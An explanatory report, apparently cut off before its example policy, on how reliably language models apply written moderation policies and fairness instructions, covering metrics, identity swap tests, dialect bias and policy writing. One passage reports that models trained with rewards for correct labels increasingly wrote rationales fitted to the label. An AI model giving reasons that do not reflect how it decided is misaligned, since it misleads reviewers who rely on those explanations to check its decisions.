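# How reliably language models apply written fairness and policy instructions in content moderation

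## How a language model moderates content from a written policy

Content moderation means finding posts, comments, images and other material that break the law or a platform's own rules, and deciding whether to leave them up, restrict them or take them down. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 law on online platforms, counts these activities as moderation "whether automated or not" (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*). Platforms set out their rules in written policies, which have grown long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's.

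A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and recent ones can follow written instructions. An operator can therefore give the model a policy and a post and ask whether the post breaks the policy. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement "policy-as-prompt" in their paper of that name. It competes with three older methods, which most platforms keep using after they adopt it.

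### The older methods

Human review is the oldest way to moderate content. Reviewers work from detailed guidelines. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note in *CoPE* that platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use their own discretion, because hundreds or thousands of people have to reach the same decision on the same post. Reviewers still disagree and get tired, and they suffer from what they have to look at.

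Keyword rules remove any post that contains a listed word, and hash-matching removes files whose digital fingerprint matches that of a known file. Both are fast and cost little to run. However, keyword rules miss listed words that are spelled slightly differently, and they remove posts that quote an insult to complain about it as well as posts that use it as an insult.

Trained classifiers came next. People label thousands of posts as violating or permitted, and a program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that the classifier is not given the policy itself and has to infer the rule from what the flagged examples have in common. If the platform changes the policy, people must label new examples and engineers must retrain the classifier.

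Perspective API is the classifier researchers have used most. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Users could not give it their own policy, and Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, 49% fewer counted as toxic.

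Jigsaw is retiring it, and the service runs until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and weaker demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no help with migration. After the service closes, nobody will be able to rerun the published measurements that depended on it.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a forum's rule is to remove posts that threaten a person with violence but allow posts that quote a threat to report it. A member writes, "He told me 'I'll break your legs.' Can a moderator look at this?" A model that applies the rule as written leaves the post up, while a keyword filter would probably remove it.

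To get that decision, the software joins three texts into one prompt: an instruction that sets the task and the form of the answer, the policy, and the post. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard for this job, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts the policy in the system message, which the operator controls, and the post in the user message. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample prompt from Meta that also has slots for the poster's username, profile text, stated country, follower count and recent posts. These details can settle a hard case, but a name or country can also hint at the poster's group, and the decision may then depend on it.

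The model returns a label, which can be just a 0 or 1. The operator can also ask for the identifier of the broken rule or a short reason. A reason helps whoever checks the decision later, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached it. When Liu and colleagues trained models with rewards for the correct final label, the models increasingly wrote rationales to fit that label.

Formally, let *I* be the instruction, *P* the policy and *C* the content, and let *q* be the prompt that joins them. A model with weights θ assigns a probability to each possible answer. The one that matters here is

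p = Pr_θ(y = 1 | q),

where y = 1 means that *C* violates *P*. The platform flags the post if p ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Language models write their answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a probability. For the safety model Llama Guard 3, Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes taking the probability of the first token as the score for "unsafe". The team then picks τ by trying values on posts whose correct labels it already knows. A lower threshold catches more violations and wrongly flags more permitted posts.

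Models that write out their reasoning before they answer complicate this. By the time such a model reaches the label, the reasoning has usually settled the matter, so p sits very close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. One remedy that Liu and colleagues tried is to sample several reasoning texts *r* and average over them, which approximates

Pr(y | q) = Σ_r Pr(y | r, q) · Pr(r | q).

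The gain was modest and levelled off after about four samples. On another task, the model made a first decision, answered narrower questions about the post, and then decided again. The score came from the last decision. At a threshold where nine in ten flags were correct, the share of violations caught rose from 5% to 59%.

A final rule turns the score into an action. Large platforms commonly let software act alone on high-confidence cases and send doubtful or severe ones to human reviewers. Cost also matters. Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to run Google's Gemini 3.5 once over 4,000 posts, or roughly a cent a post. At that rate, moderating the 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky over ten months of 2025 would have cost about ten million dollars. OpenAI limits this cost internally by running small, fast classifiers first and passing on only the content that looks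 relevant.

### How to score the decisions

A team checks how good the decisions are by comparing them with labels it trusts, usually from people. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the policy.

| | Violates the policy | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

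Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 970 of 1,000, or 97%. A model that never flagged anything would still score 95%, because 950 of the posts are permitted, so moderation researchers rely on other measures. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the model catches, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73, and it is low whenever either of them is low. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the model wrongly flags, here 20 of 950, or about 2%.

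Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The model and the trusted labels agree on 97% of the posts. If 5% of posts are violations and the model flagged 6% at random, it would still agree with the labels on 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.896, or 89.6%, of posts. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or about 0.71, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

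Kappa also helps show how reliable the trusted labels are. The two people who labelled posts for Majumdar and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.81, which is high. Two of the team then judged which of two models had decided better on posts where the models disagreed, and their kappa was only 0.27. On the hardest posts, precision and recall therefore compare a model's decisions with labels that are themselves in doubt.

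### An early test: 95 Reddit communities

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of the procedure, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as it stood in 2023. The test covered 95 Reddit communities, each with its own moderators and rules. For each community, the researchers gave the model the community's description and numbered rules, then showed it 500 comments that moderators had removed in 2016 and 2017 and 500 that they had left up. For each comment, the model had to output whether it would remove the comment, a list of the rules broken, a severity rating from 1 to 5 and an explanation of the decision.

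Median accuracy across communities was 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Median precision was 83% and median recall was 39.8%, so most flags were right, but the model missed about six in ten removals. Accuracy was 81.5% in r/movies but only 38.5% in r/askscience and 41.7% in r/AskHistorians, two communities where experts answer questions and moderators need outside knowledge to judge a reply.

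Some of that shortfall probably comes from how the test was set up. The model saw each comment without the conversation around it. The researchers also seem to have collected the rules years after the moderators made their decisions, and the rules may have changed in that time.

The most lasting finding from Kumar and colleagues is that moderation can change between versions of the same model. They ran the same prompts and comments through the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. Median recall dropped from 63% to 40%, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. A community that relied on the model would have seen its moderation loosen without any rule change, the same problem Perspective's users had with unannounced retraining.

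The scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for a later version of GPT-3.5 and recommends GPT-5 mini or GPT-4.1 mini instead. *The Gray Area* (2026) still uses the same design. It gives models such as GPT-5 Mini a community's description, its rules and a comment. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found that later models were still only moderately accurate on local rules and had particular trouble with those that go beyond incivility and hate speech.

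### Three kinds of model

GPT-3.5, the later GPT models and Gemini are general-purpose models, which are trained to follow many kinds of instructions and are not built for moderation.

A fixed-taxonomy safety model is further trained to detect a list of harms that its maker defined. Meta's Llama Guard 4, for example, has 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate and self-harm. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the numbers of any categories violated. Meta designed it to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The list isn't entirely fixed, because Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* invites developers to rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, but the model may not follow the new descriptions.

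A policy-reading classifier is a model trained to apply whatever policy it receives at the time of use. Examples include gpt-oss-safeguard and Chakrabarti and colleagues' CoPE, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. *SingGuard* (2026) states a strict version of this principle, in which the model's answer depends on the active policy. The model may therefore label a harmful post safe if no rule covers it, and it must enforce a rule the operator has just added.

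Majumdar and colleagues compared all three kinds on 1,000 random Bluesky posts that combined text and images, with the platform's own system as a baseline. Except where noted, the models received Bluesky's full policy.

| System | Kind | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | General-purpose | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama 4 | General-purpose | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | General-purpose | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
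| Llama Guard 4 | Fixed-taxonomy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | Fixed-taxonomy | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | Policy-reading | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's deployed system | Software and human moderators | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The Llama rows are the most informative because Llama Guard 4 is a version of Llama 4 with extra safety training. Giving Llama Guard 4 Bluesky's policy improved its results, but it still did much worse than Llama 4. The extra training seems to have made it worse at applying someone else's rules.

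The evidence on policy-reading classifiers is mixed. Majumdar and colleagues found that Shieldstral caught nearly all violating posts but flagged a third of all posts. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard beat its much larger GPT-5 on tests with several policies at once, and Chakrabarti and colleagues found CoPE at least as accurate as leading general-purpose models. However, OpenAI and Chakrabarti and colleagues were testing their own models, and Majumdar and colleagues tested only one policy-reading classifier. Their random sample also contained only about 27 violating posts, so a single post changes recall by nearly four percentage points. Which kind of model works best is not settled, and a platform would benefit from comparing them on its own posts.

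### Changing the decisions

An operator who is unhappy with a model's decisions can change them in four ways. Prompt steering means rewriting the model's instructions, which takes effect at once and needs no labelled posts. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the task, as Liu and colleagues did for three of Meta's own moderation tasks. Activation steering changes the model's internal numerical states while it runs, to strengthen or remove a concept. It is still mostly a research technique, and *AdaGuard* (2026) mentions work that steers "latent safety directions" this way. In human review, people check some of the model's decisions and overrule the wrong ones.

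Prompt steering is by far the easiest of these, and a platform could try to handle fairness the same way, by adding a sentence that tells the model to treat groups alike. The usual scores don't measure whether that works, because they don't separate errors by group. In the invented table above, all 20 wrongly flagged posts could come from speakers of one dialect, and every figure would stay the same. Jigsaw's early evaluations found this kind of failure in Perspective, which scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. Majumdar and colleagues left the study of group differences in their models' decisions for future work.

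Anyone who sets up or evaluates such a system therefore needs to check whether the model applies the rule as written and whether it applies the rule the same way regardless of who wrote the post or whom the post is about.

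## What counts as an unfair decision and how to measure it

A moderation model can be unfair in at least four ways, and each needs its own measurement because a model can do well on one and badly on another. A claim that a model "passed a bias test" therefore means little unless the tester says which kind of bias the test measured.

The formulas below use four symbols. V is 1 if a post really breaks the policy and 0 if the policy permits it. D is 1 if the model flags the post and 0 if it does not. A is the author group, the group the writer belongs to. G is the target group, the group the post is about.

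### Four ways to be unfair

The model may judge the same sentence differently depending on the target group. Suppose a policy protects all religions, and the model flags "Muslims are disgusting" but leaves up "Christians are disgusting". An identity swap test looks for this by changing only the group named in a text. For *n* pairs of texts xᵢ and xᵢ′ that differ only in the group,

flip rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[D(xᵢ) ≠ D(xᵢ′)],

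where 1[…] is 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. The flip rate does not show which group comes off worse. For that, the tester averages the differences in p, the probability of a violation that the model assigns:

score gap = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)].

With many groups, a tester can use the variance across them instead, as the prompting method FairToT does.

The model may also flag permitted posts from one author group more often. The false positive rate for author group *a* is

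FPRₐ = Pr(D = 1 | V = 0, A = a),

and the unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates. Speakers of a dialect can suffer from this even if their posts never name a group.

Attacks on one target group may get past the model more often than attacks on another. The false negative rate for target group *g* is

FNR_g = Pr(D = 0 | V = 1, G = g),

which is 1 minus the recall for attacks on that group.

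Finally, the policy itself may be unequal. If it forbids abuse based on race and religion but leaves out disability, a model that permits abuse of disabled people makes no mistake under the policy, and its error rates look clean. Detecting the problem takes a second label, V*, from a standard outside the policy, such as the law or the platform's public commitments. The tester then compares groups on

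Pr(V = 0 | V* = 1, G = g),

the share of attacks on each group that the policy lets through. The remedy is to rewrite the policy, since a more obedient model would only apply the gap more reliably.

### Where these definitions conflict

Two forum members each caption a photo "Look at these queers." One is a gay man posting a picture of his friends, and the other is mocking strangers. The forum bans slurs but allows reclaimed ones, which members of a group now use to express pride or closeness though the words were once used against them.

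A model that ignores the author's identity makes the same decision on both posts. It passes a swap test that changes only the author's stated identity, but one of its two decisions must be wrong. If it removes both posts, the false positive rate rises only for gay authors, because only they write the permitted version. If it leaves both up, it misses an attack on gay people. A model that gets both posts right must change its decision with the author's identity, so it fails the swap test.

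The same problem arises when the swap changes the target group. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) introduced "counterfactual token fairness", which requires a classifier's output to stay stable when one identity term replaces another. The paper also gives a case where the output should change. A harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the swap turns the phrase into "white power". Passing a swap test is therefore desirable only where the policy makes identity irrelevant.

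By default, models treat slurs differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, on identical content. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while other systems seemed to judge the sentence by its overall sentiment. If an operator doesn't specify which approach it wants, the outcome will depend on the model's default.

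### How to build an identity swap test

1. Write sentences with a slot for the group, such as "I can't stand [group]" and "My neighbours are [group]". Include sentences that break the policy and sentences that it permits, because a model can be even-handed on one and not on the other.
2. Fill the slot with several terms for each group, and keep them comparable. A neutral word for one group and an insult for another would spoil the comparison.
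3. Have people read the finished sentences and take out any pair for which the policy calls for different answers.
4. Run every version with the same prompt and settings, more than once. The repeats measure jitter, which is how often the answer changes when nothing in the prompt does.
5. Reword the original sentences without changing the group or the meaning, and count how often that changes the decision.

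Testers often don't check whether a neutral rewording also changes the model's answers, and this check can reverse the conclusion. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Without the paraphrase test, the result would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias, when the model was in fact sensitive to almost any edit.

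Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the swap with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens. For each text, the tester measures how much more the output changes under the swap than under the paraphrase, then tests whether the average difference is above zero. Comparing probabilities instead of final decisions reveals changes that don't show up in a flip rate, such as a drop from 0.95 to 0.85. The gain will be smaller for models that reason before they answer, since their probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A clear gender bias remained when Yang and colleagues applied the paraphrase control to a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

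### Hate against women in four current models

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports an identity swap test run on four models in September 2026. The test used 421 templates, 325 hateful and 96 not, from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Each template exists in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The prompt asked the models to detect hate speech and give a label, a confidence score and a short reason, but it contained no policy.

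Their measure is excess error. Let e_tg be 1 if the model is wrong about template *t* when it names group *g*, and 0 otherwise. Over a set of templates T,

Δ_g = (1/|T|) Σ_t [e_tg − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e_th].

The measure is the error for one group minus the average error for the other six on the same template, averaged over templates. General sensitivity to wording should raise the errors for all seven groups similarly, so the subtraction removes most of it, whereas a flip rate would include it.

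All four models scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, but their results on excess misses were less favourable. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of hateful sentences labelled correctly and the share of non-hateful sentences labelled correctly.

| Model | Excess misses of hate against women, in percentage points (95% interval) | Hateful templates where the decision changed with the group |
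|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

The reasons the models gave follow a pattern. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech based on gender identity. Wang and Song found this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups.

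Some of these pairs are less symmetrical than they look, because "woman" is the ordinary word for an individual, while "trans person" draws attention to a group. HateCheck labels a threat to murder "that woman" and the same threat to "that trans person" as hateful, but it is not obviously unreasonable for a model to treat the first as aimed at one person and the second as hatred of a group. The true gap may therefore be somewhat smaller than 8.3 points. It is unlikely to be zero, because Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can only be about the group.

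Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet the gap for women fell only to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. HateCheck counts those decisions as errors, but they are correct under the definition in the prompt, so this is a clear case of a model faithfully applying an unequal policy.

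GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. The excess shrank to 3.6 points when the comparison used only templates identical across groups. Eight of GLM's 13 wrongful flags on statements about Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A swap test cannot detect this harm because it leaves out sentences that have no counterpart for the other groups.

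The study covers short, artificial English sentences and four models from Chinese companies. It does not show how large the gap is on real posts, or whether it exists in the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### Comparing error rates on real posts

Swap tests are also hard to use for comparing author groups, since most posts do not state who wrote them. The alternative is to collect real posts from each group, label them and compare error rates. In the invented example below, 2.7% of posts break the policy, the same share as in the random Bluesky sample that Majumdar and colleagues used.

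| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Posts that break the policy | 135 | 135 |
| Of these, caught (70% recall) | about 95 | about 95 |
| Permitted posts | 4,865 | 4,865 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 2% |
| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | about 49 | about 97 |
| Precision | about 66% | about 49% |

Permitted posts outnumber violations by 36 to 1, so small error rates produce many errors. With a gap of one percentage point, Group 2 has twice as many permitted posts removed as Group 1, and about half of the flags against its members are mistakes. Accuracy differs little between the groups (98.2% against 97.2%).

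Precision needs care as a fairness measure because it depends on how often each group breaks the rules, as well as on the classifier's error rates. Suppose recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 1% for everyone, but 1% of one group's posts and 5% of another's break the rules. Precision is then about 41% for the first group and 79% for the second. When violation rates differ, an imperfect classifier with equal error rates will have unequal precision, so a platform has to decide whether it cares about equal error rates or equal precision.

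### How many posts a comparison needs

To detect a difference between two false positive rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs roughly this many permitted posts from each group:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for 5% significance, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding the gap if it is real. For rates of 1% and 2%,

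n = 2.80² × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

The example above has enough posts to detect the gap. A test with 500 permitted posts per group would detect the same gap only about one time in four, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that there is no gap.

Missed violations are harder to study because violations are rare. Distinguishing 70% recall from 60% takes about 350 violating posts per group. If 2.7% of posts are violations, a team would have to label about 13,000 random posts from each group to find that many. Teams can save labour by searching for likely violations, but if they search with an existing classifier, they will not find the violations it misses.

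Comparing many groups at once can make a fair system look unfair by chance. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated ten groups that each had a true error rate of 10%. The gap between the best and worst groups still averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 posts per group, and 4.6 with 400. They recommend shuffling the results among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance alone produces, and then comparing the real gap with that.

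Sabadin and colleagues also show why a tester has to report both false positives and false negatives. They ran a small safety model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, on test sentences in eleven languages. It flagged 23% of harmless sentences in Hindi written in Latin script, the lowest rate of any language, so by false positives alone these speakers fared best. But it also missed 72% of the implicit hate in that language, the highest rate.

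### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used both methods on five commercial moderation services, sending more than five million queries between March and August 2024. These services score text against their makers' own categories, not an operator's policy, so the results describe the tools that a written policy would replace.

The team first measured errors on four labelled datasets, each half hateful and half not. Two of them show the pattern: ToxiGen, which consists mostly of machine-written statements that express hate indirectly, and HateXplain, which contains short, explicit posts by people.

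| Service | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | ToxiGen: missed | HateXplain: wrongly flagged | HateXplain: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 52% | 44% | 20% |
| Google | 39% | 36% | 77% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% | 64% | 61% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 33% | 41% | 9% |
| Perspective | 1% | 75% | 42% | 21% |

(One figure looks wrong. On a dataset that is half hateful, OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70% on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54%, not 33%.)

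Most services missed a lot of indirect hate and flagged a lot of harmless speech that used explicit language. Results for some groups were extreme. For example, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

For the swap test, Hartmann and colleagues chose 34 pairs of neutral terms, each matching a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group. They applied the pairs to about 25,700 artificial sentences and 9,200 from HateXplain. The test relies on the assumption that the paired terms have equivalent meanings and that neither interacts in a special way with the rest of the sentence. This assumption is safer for simple artificial sentences than for real posts. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the hate scores most, in every service and both sets of sentences. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but 0.05 for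 the broader LGBTQ label. Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the paired terms for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

The two methods did not always give the same result. Because Google's false positive rates were high, the team expected the swap test to show a strong penalty for Muslim identity terms, but they did not find one. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have triggered the flags instead. A service can do well when a tester swaps one group's name for another's and still penalise topics that people in one group discuss.

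The audit covers only English-language services in 2024, and its error rates depend on the accuracy of the labels. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the apparent errors, they judged 2% to 13% of the wrongful flags to be hateful after all, depending on the service, and 7% to 12% of the misses to be harmless.

### The 2019 findings on dialect

Concern about unfairness to some groups of authors goes back largely to two studies of African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans use. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% for toxicity and "I saw him yesterday" at under 10%, though the two mean the same thing in this dialect.

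Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible only if at most about one in eight of the African American English tweets had a label other than "offensive". The classifier could therefore be accurate by calling nearly every tweet in the dialect offensive, and a team that compared only accuracy would have concluded that it was biased against white-aligned English.

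In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five datasets and ran the classifiers on tweets from users whose language resembled that of mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers put the Black-aligned tweets in a negative category significantly more often. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

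These tweets had no labels, so Davidson and colleagues compared flag rates, Pr(D = 1 | A = a), rather than false positive rates. A difference in flag rates could mean that one group breaks the rules more often. To check, they compared only tweets that contained the same offensive word. The gap shrank in most cases but did not go away.

Both studies tested classifiers that learned from labelled examples, and such classifiers are still around. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an older public model, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others, and the model flagged more of the African American English tweets at almost any threshold. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so this study also effectively compares flag rates.

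Language models have not clearly solved the problem of unfair decisions. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity can flip a model's hate speech label, and that the share of labels that flip varies with the speaker's ethnicity. Larger models' labels flipped less often.

### When the labels are biased

Every error rate above depends on V, which usually comes from people. Sap and colleagues tested how much those people's assumptions matter by asking workers to rate 1,351 tweets. They told some workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, and asked others to consider the author's likely race. Workers given neither prompt said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when workers were told the dialect and 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. The tweets were the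 same, so at least some of the labels given without this information reflected what workers did not know about the dialect. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Annotators' beliefs affect their labels, as does their knowledge. In a 2022 study by Sap and others, summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, annotators with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. If such annotators supply the labels, a model that copies them will have low measured error for every group. Its unfairness won't show up in the error rates, and a fairer model will appear to make more errors.

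*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined whose judgment existing labels reflect. It asked volunteers from many countries to rate 300 posts from a hate speech dataset, then correlated each group's average ratings with the original labels. The correlation was 0.69 for white participants, 0.56 for Black participants and 0.43 for Latino participants. It was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for non-native speakers. GPT-4's decisions also correlated more strongly with native speakers' ratings (0.42) than with non-native speakers' (0.36), but the gap was smaller.

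Part of this difference is probably noise. White participants gave about six ratings per post and Black participants about one. Averages based on fewer ratings are less stable, which lowers the correlation regardless of what the group believes. The same problem affects the comparison by language. Santy and colleagues also caution that people within a demographic group disagree with each other.

A team can reduce the problem by asking annotators whether a post breaks a particular rule, instead of whether it is offensive. That leaves less room for personal taste, but an annotator who does not know the dialect may still read "his ass" as an insult. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that test sets record who labelled the posts, how they relate to the community concerned and how they resolved disagreements.

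## Writing a policy the model can apply

Most platforms already have a written policy, but pasting it into the prompt often gives disappointing results because it was written for human reviewers. Reviewers get training, ask colleagues about unusual cases and know roughly what each rule is for. A model gets only the text and fills any gaps with whatever it learned in training.

Bad wording affects a trained classifier less than a prompted model. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, point out that a classifier learns from so many labelled examples that individual misreadings of the guidelines partly average out. If a prompted model misreads a sentence in the policy, it can make the same mistake on every post.

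### Why policies written for people fail

Vague terms leave interpretation to the model. Bluesky's one-line definition of its "intolerant" label, discrimination against protected groups, doesn't list the groups or explain what counts as discrimination. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) report in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that when a hate speech policy has this gap, models tend to overlook some groups, such as those defined by gender, or protect groups the platform didn't intend to cover, such as hobbyists.

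Unstated exceptions cause wrongful flags. A human reviewer will usually realise that "this bloody printer" is not an attack on anyone. Bluesky's one-line definition of "rude" covers crude language in general, so a model that applies it literally would flag the phrase.

Rules can also conflict. Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's policy and the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled the post a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence. Qwen3.5 left it unlabelled, citing the allowance for provocative political opinion. Both rules are in the policy, and the passages the models quoted don't establish which takes precedence.

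The effect of policy length is more disputed. Willner and Chakrabarti found in 2024 that models lost track of longer instructions, and Palla and colleagues cite research in which performance fell well before the input reached the model's limit. The newer evidence from Bluesky, discussed below, is more favorable to long policies.

Better wording won't solve every problem. Palla's team gives the example of a user who asks a music service for "songs for a guilt-free feast", which sounds harmless but may allude to disordered eating. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues more broadly that moderation also needs context, deliberation and appeals, which a policy in a prompt does not provide.

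### The parts of a usable policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues gave every policy they wrote for CoPE the same four parts: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the policy, a list of what is exempt, and borderline examples. OpenAI recommends much the same in its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard, which it wrote with ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools. The guide also recommends an instruction at the top that specifies the format of the answer.

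A hate speech policy depends most on its definitions, and they are easy to get slightly wrong. Willner and Chakrabarti define a slur as a name for a group with an inherent negative connotation, and they exclude reclaimed slurs, which they describe as words that are now typically positive or neutral. The decision depends on how someone uses a word, but this definition classifies only the word itself, so it cannot separate the two "Look at these queers" captions in the earlier example.

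The lists of violations and exemptions work best when a reader can check them against the post. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that required judging whether a claim was true or what the post's author intended. That standard would exclude a rule against "content meant to humiliate" but allow one against comparing people to animals.

Sources disagree somewhat about which category a policy should list first. Willner and Chakrabarti advise starting with the most common one, usually permitted content, because they think of a policy as a series of sieves in which a post stops at the first category that fits. OpenAI's template puts violations first. Neither source publishes a measurement, so a team would have to try both orders on its own labelled posts.

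OpenAI suggests including four to six short examples of borderline content, some violating and some permitted. It also advises writers to avoid "generally" and "usually", to state which rule wins in a conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. The output instruction should appear near the top and again before the examples. Asking the model for the identifier of the broken rule lets a team see which rules produce the most wrongful flags. OpenAI says that requiring a rationale makes the model reason more carefully, but gives no figures.

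OpenAI's early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, roughly 300 to 450 English words, though gpt-oss-safeguard still gave reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Putting several policies in one prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. OpenAI therefore suggests cutting each policy to 300 to 600 tokens before combining them, and testing the effect of adding or removing policies.

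Teams can also start from existing prompts. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced safety policies formatted for gpt-oss-safeguard, and *ModerationPrompts* contains full prompts based on Bluesky's and Meta's rules.

### A vague rule made precise

Suppose a forum's rule is "No discrimination against protected groups", which is close to Bluesky's wording. The version below is an illustration, and another forum could reasonably set several of the boundaries differently.

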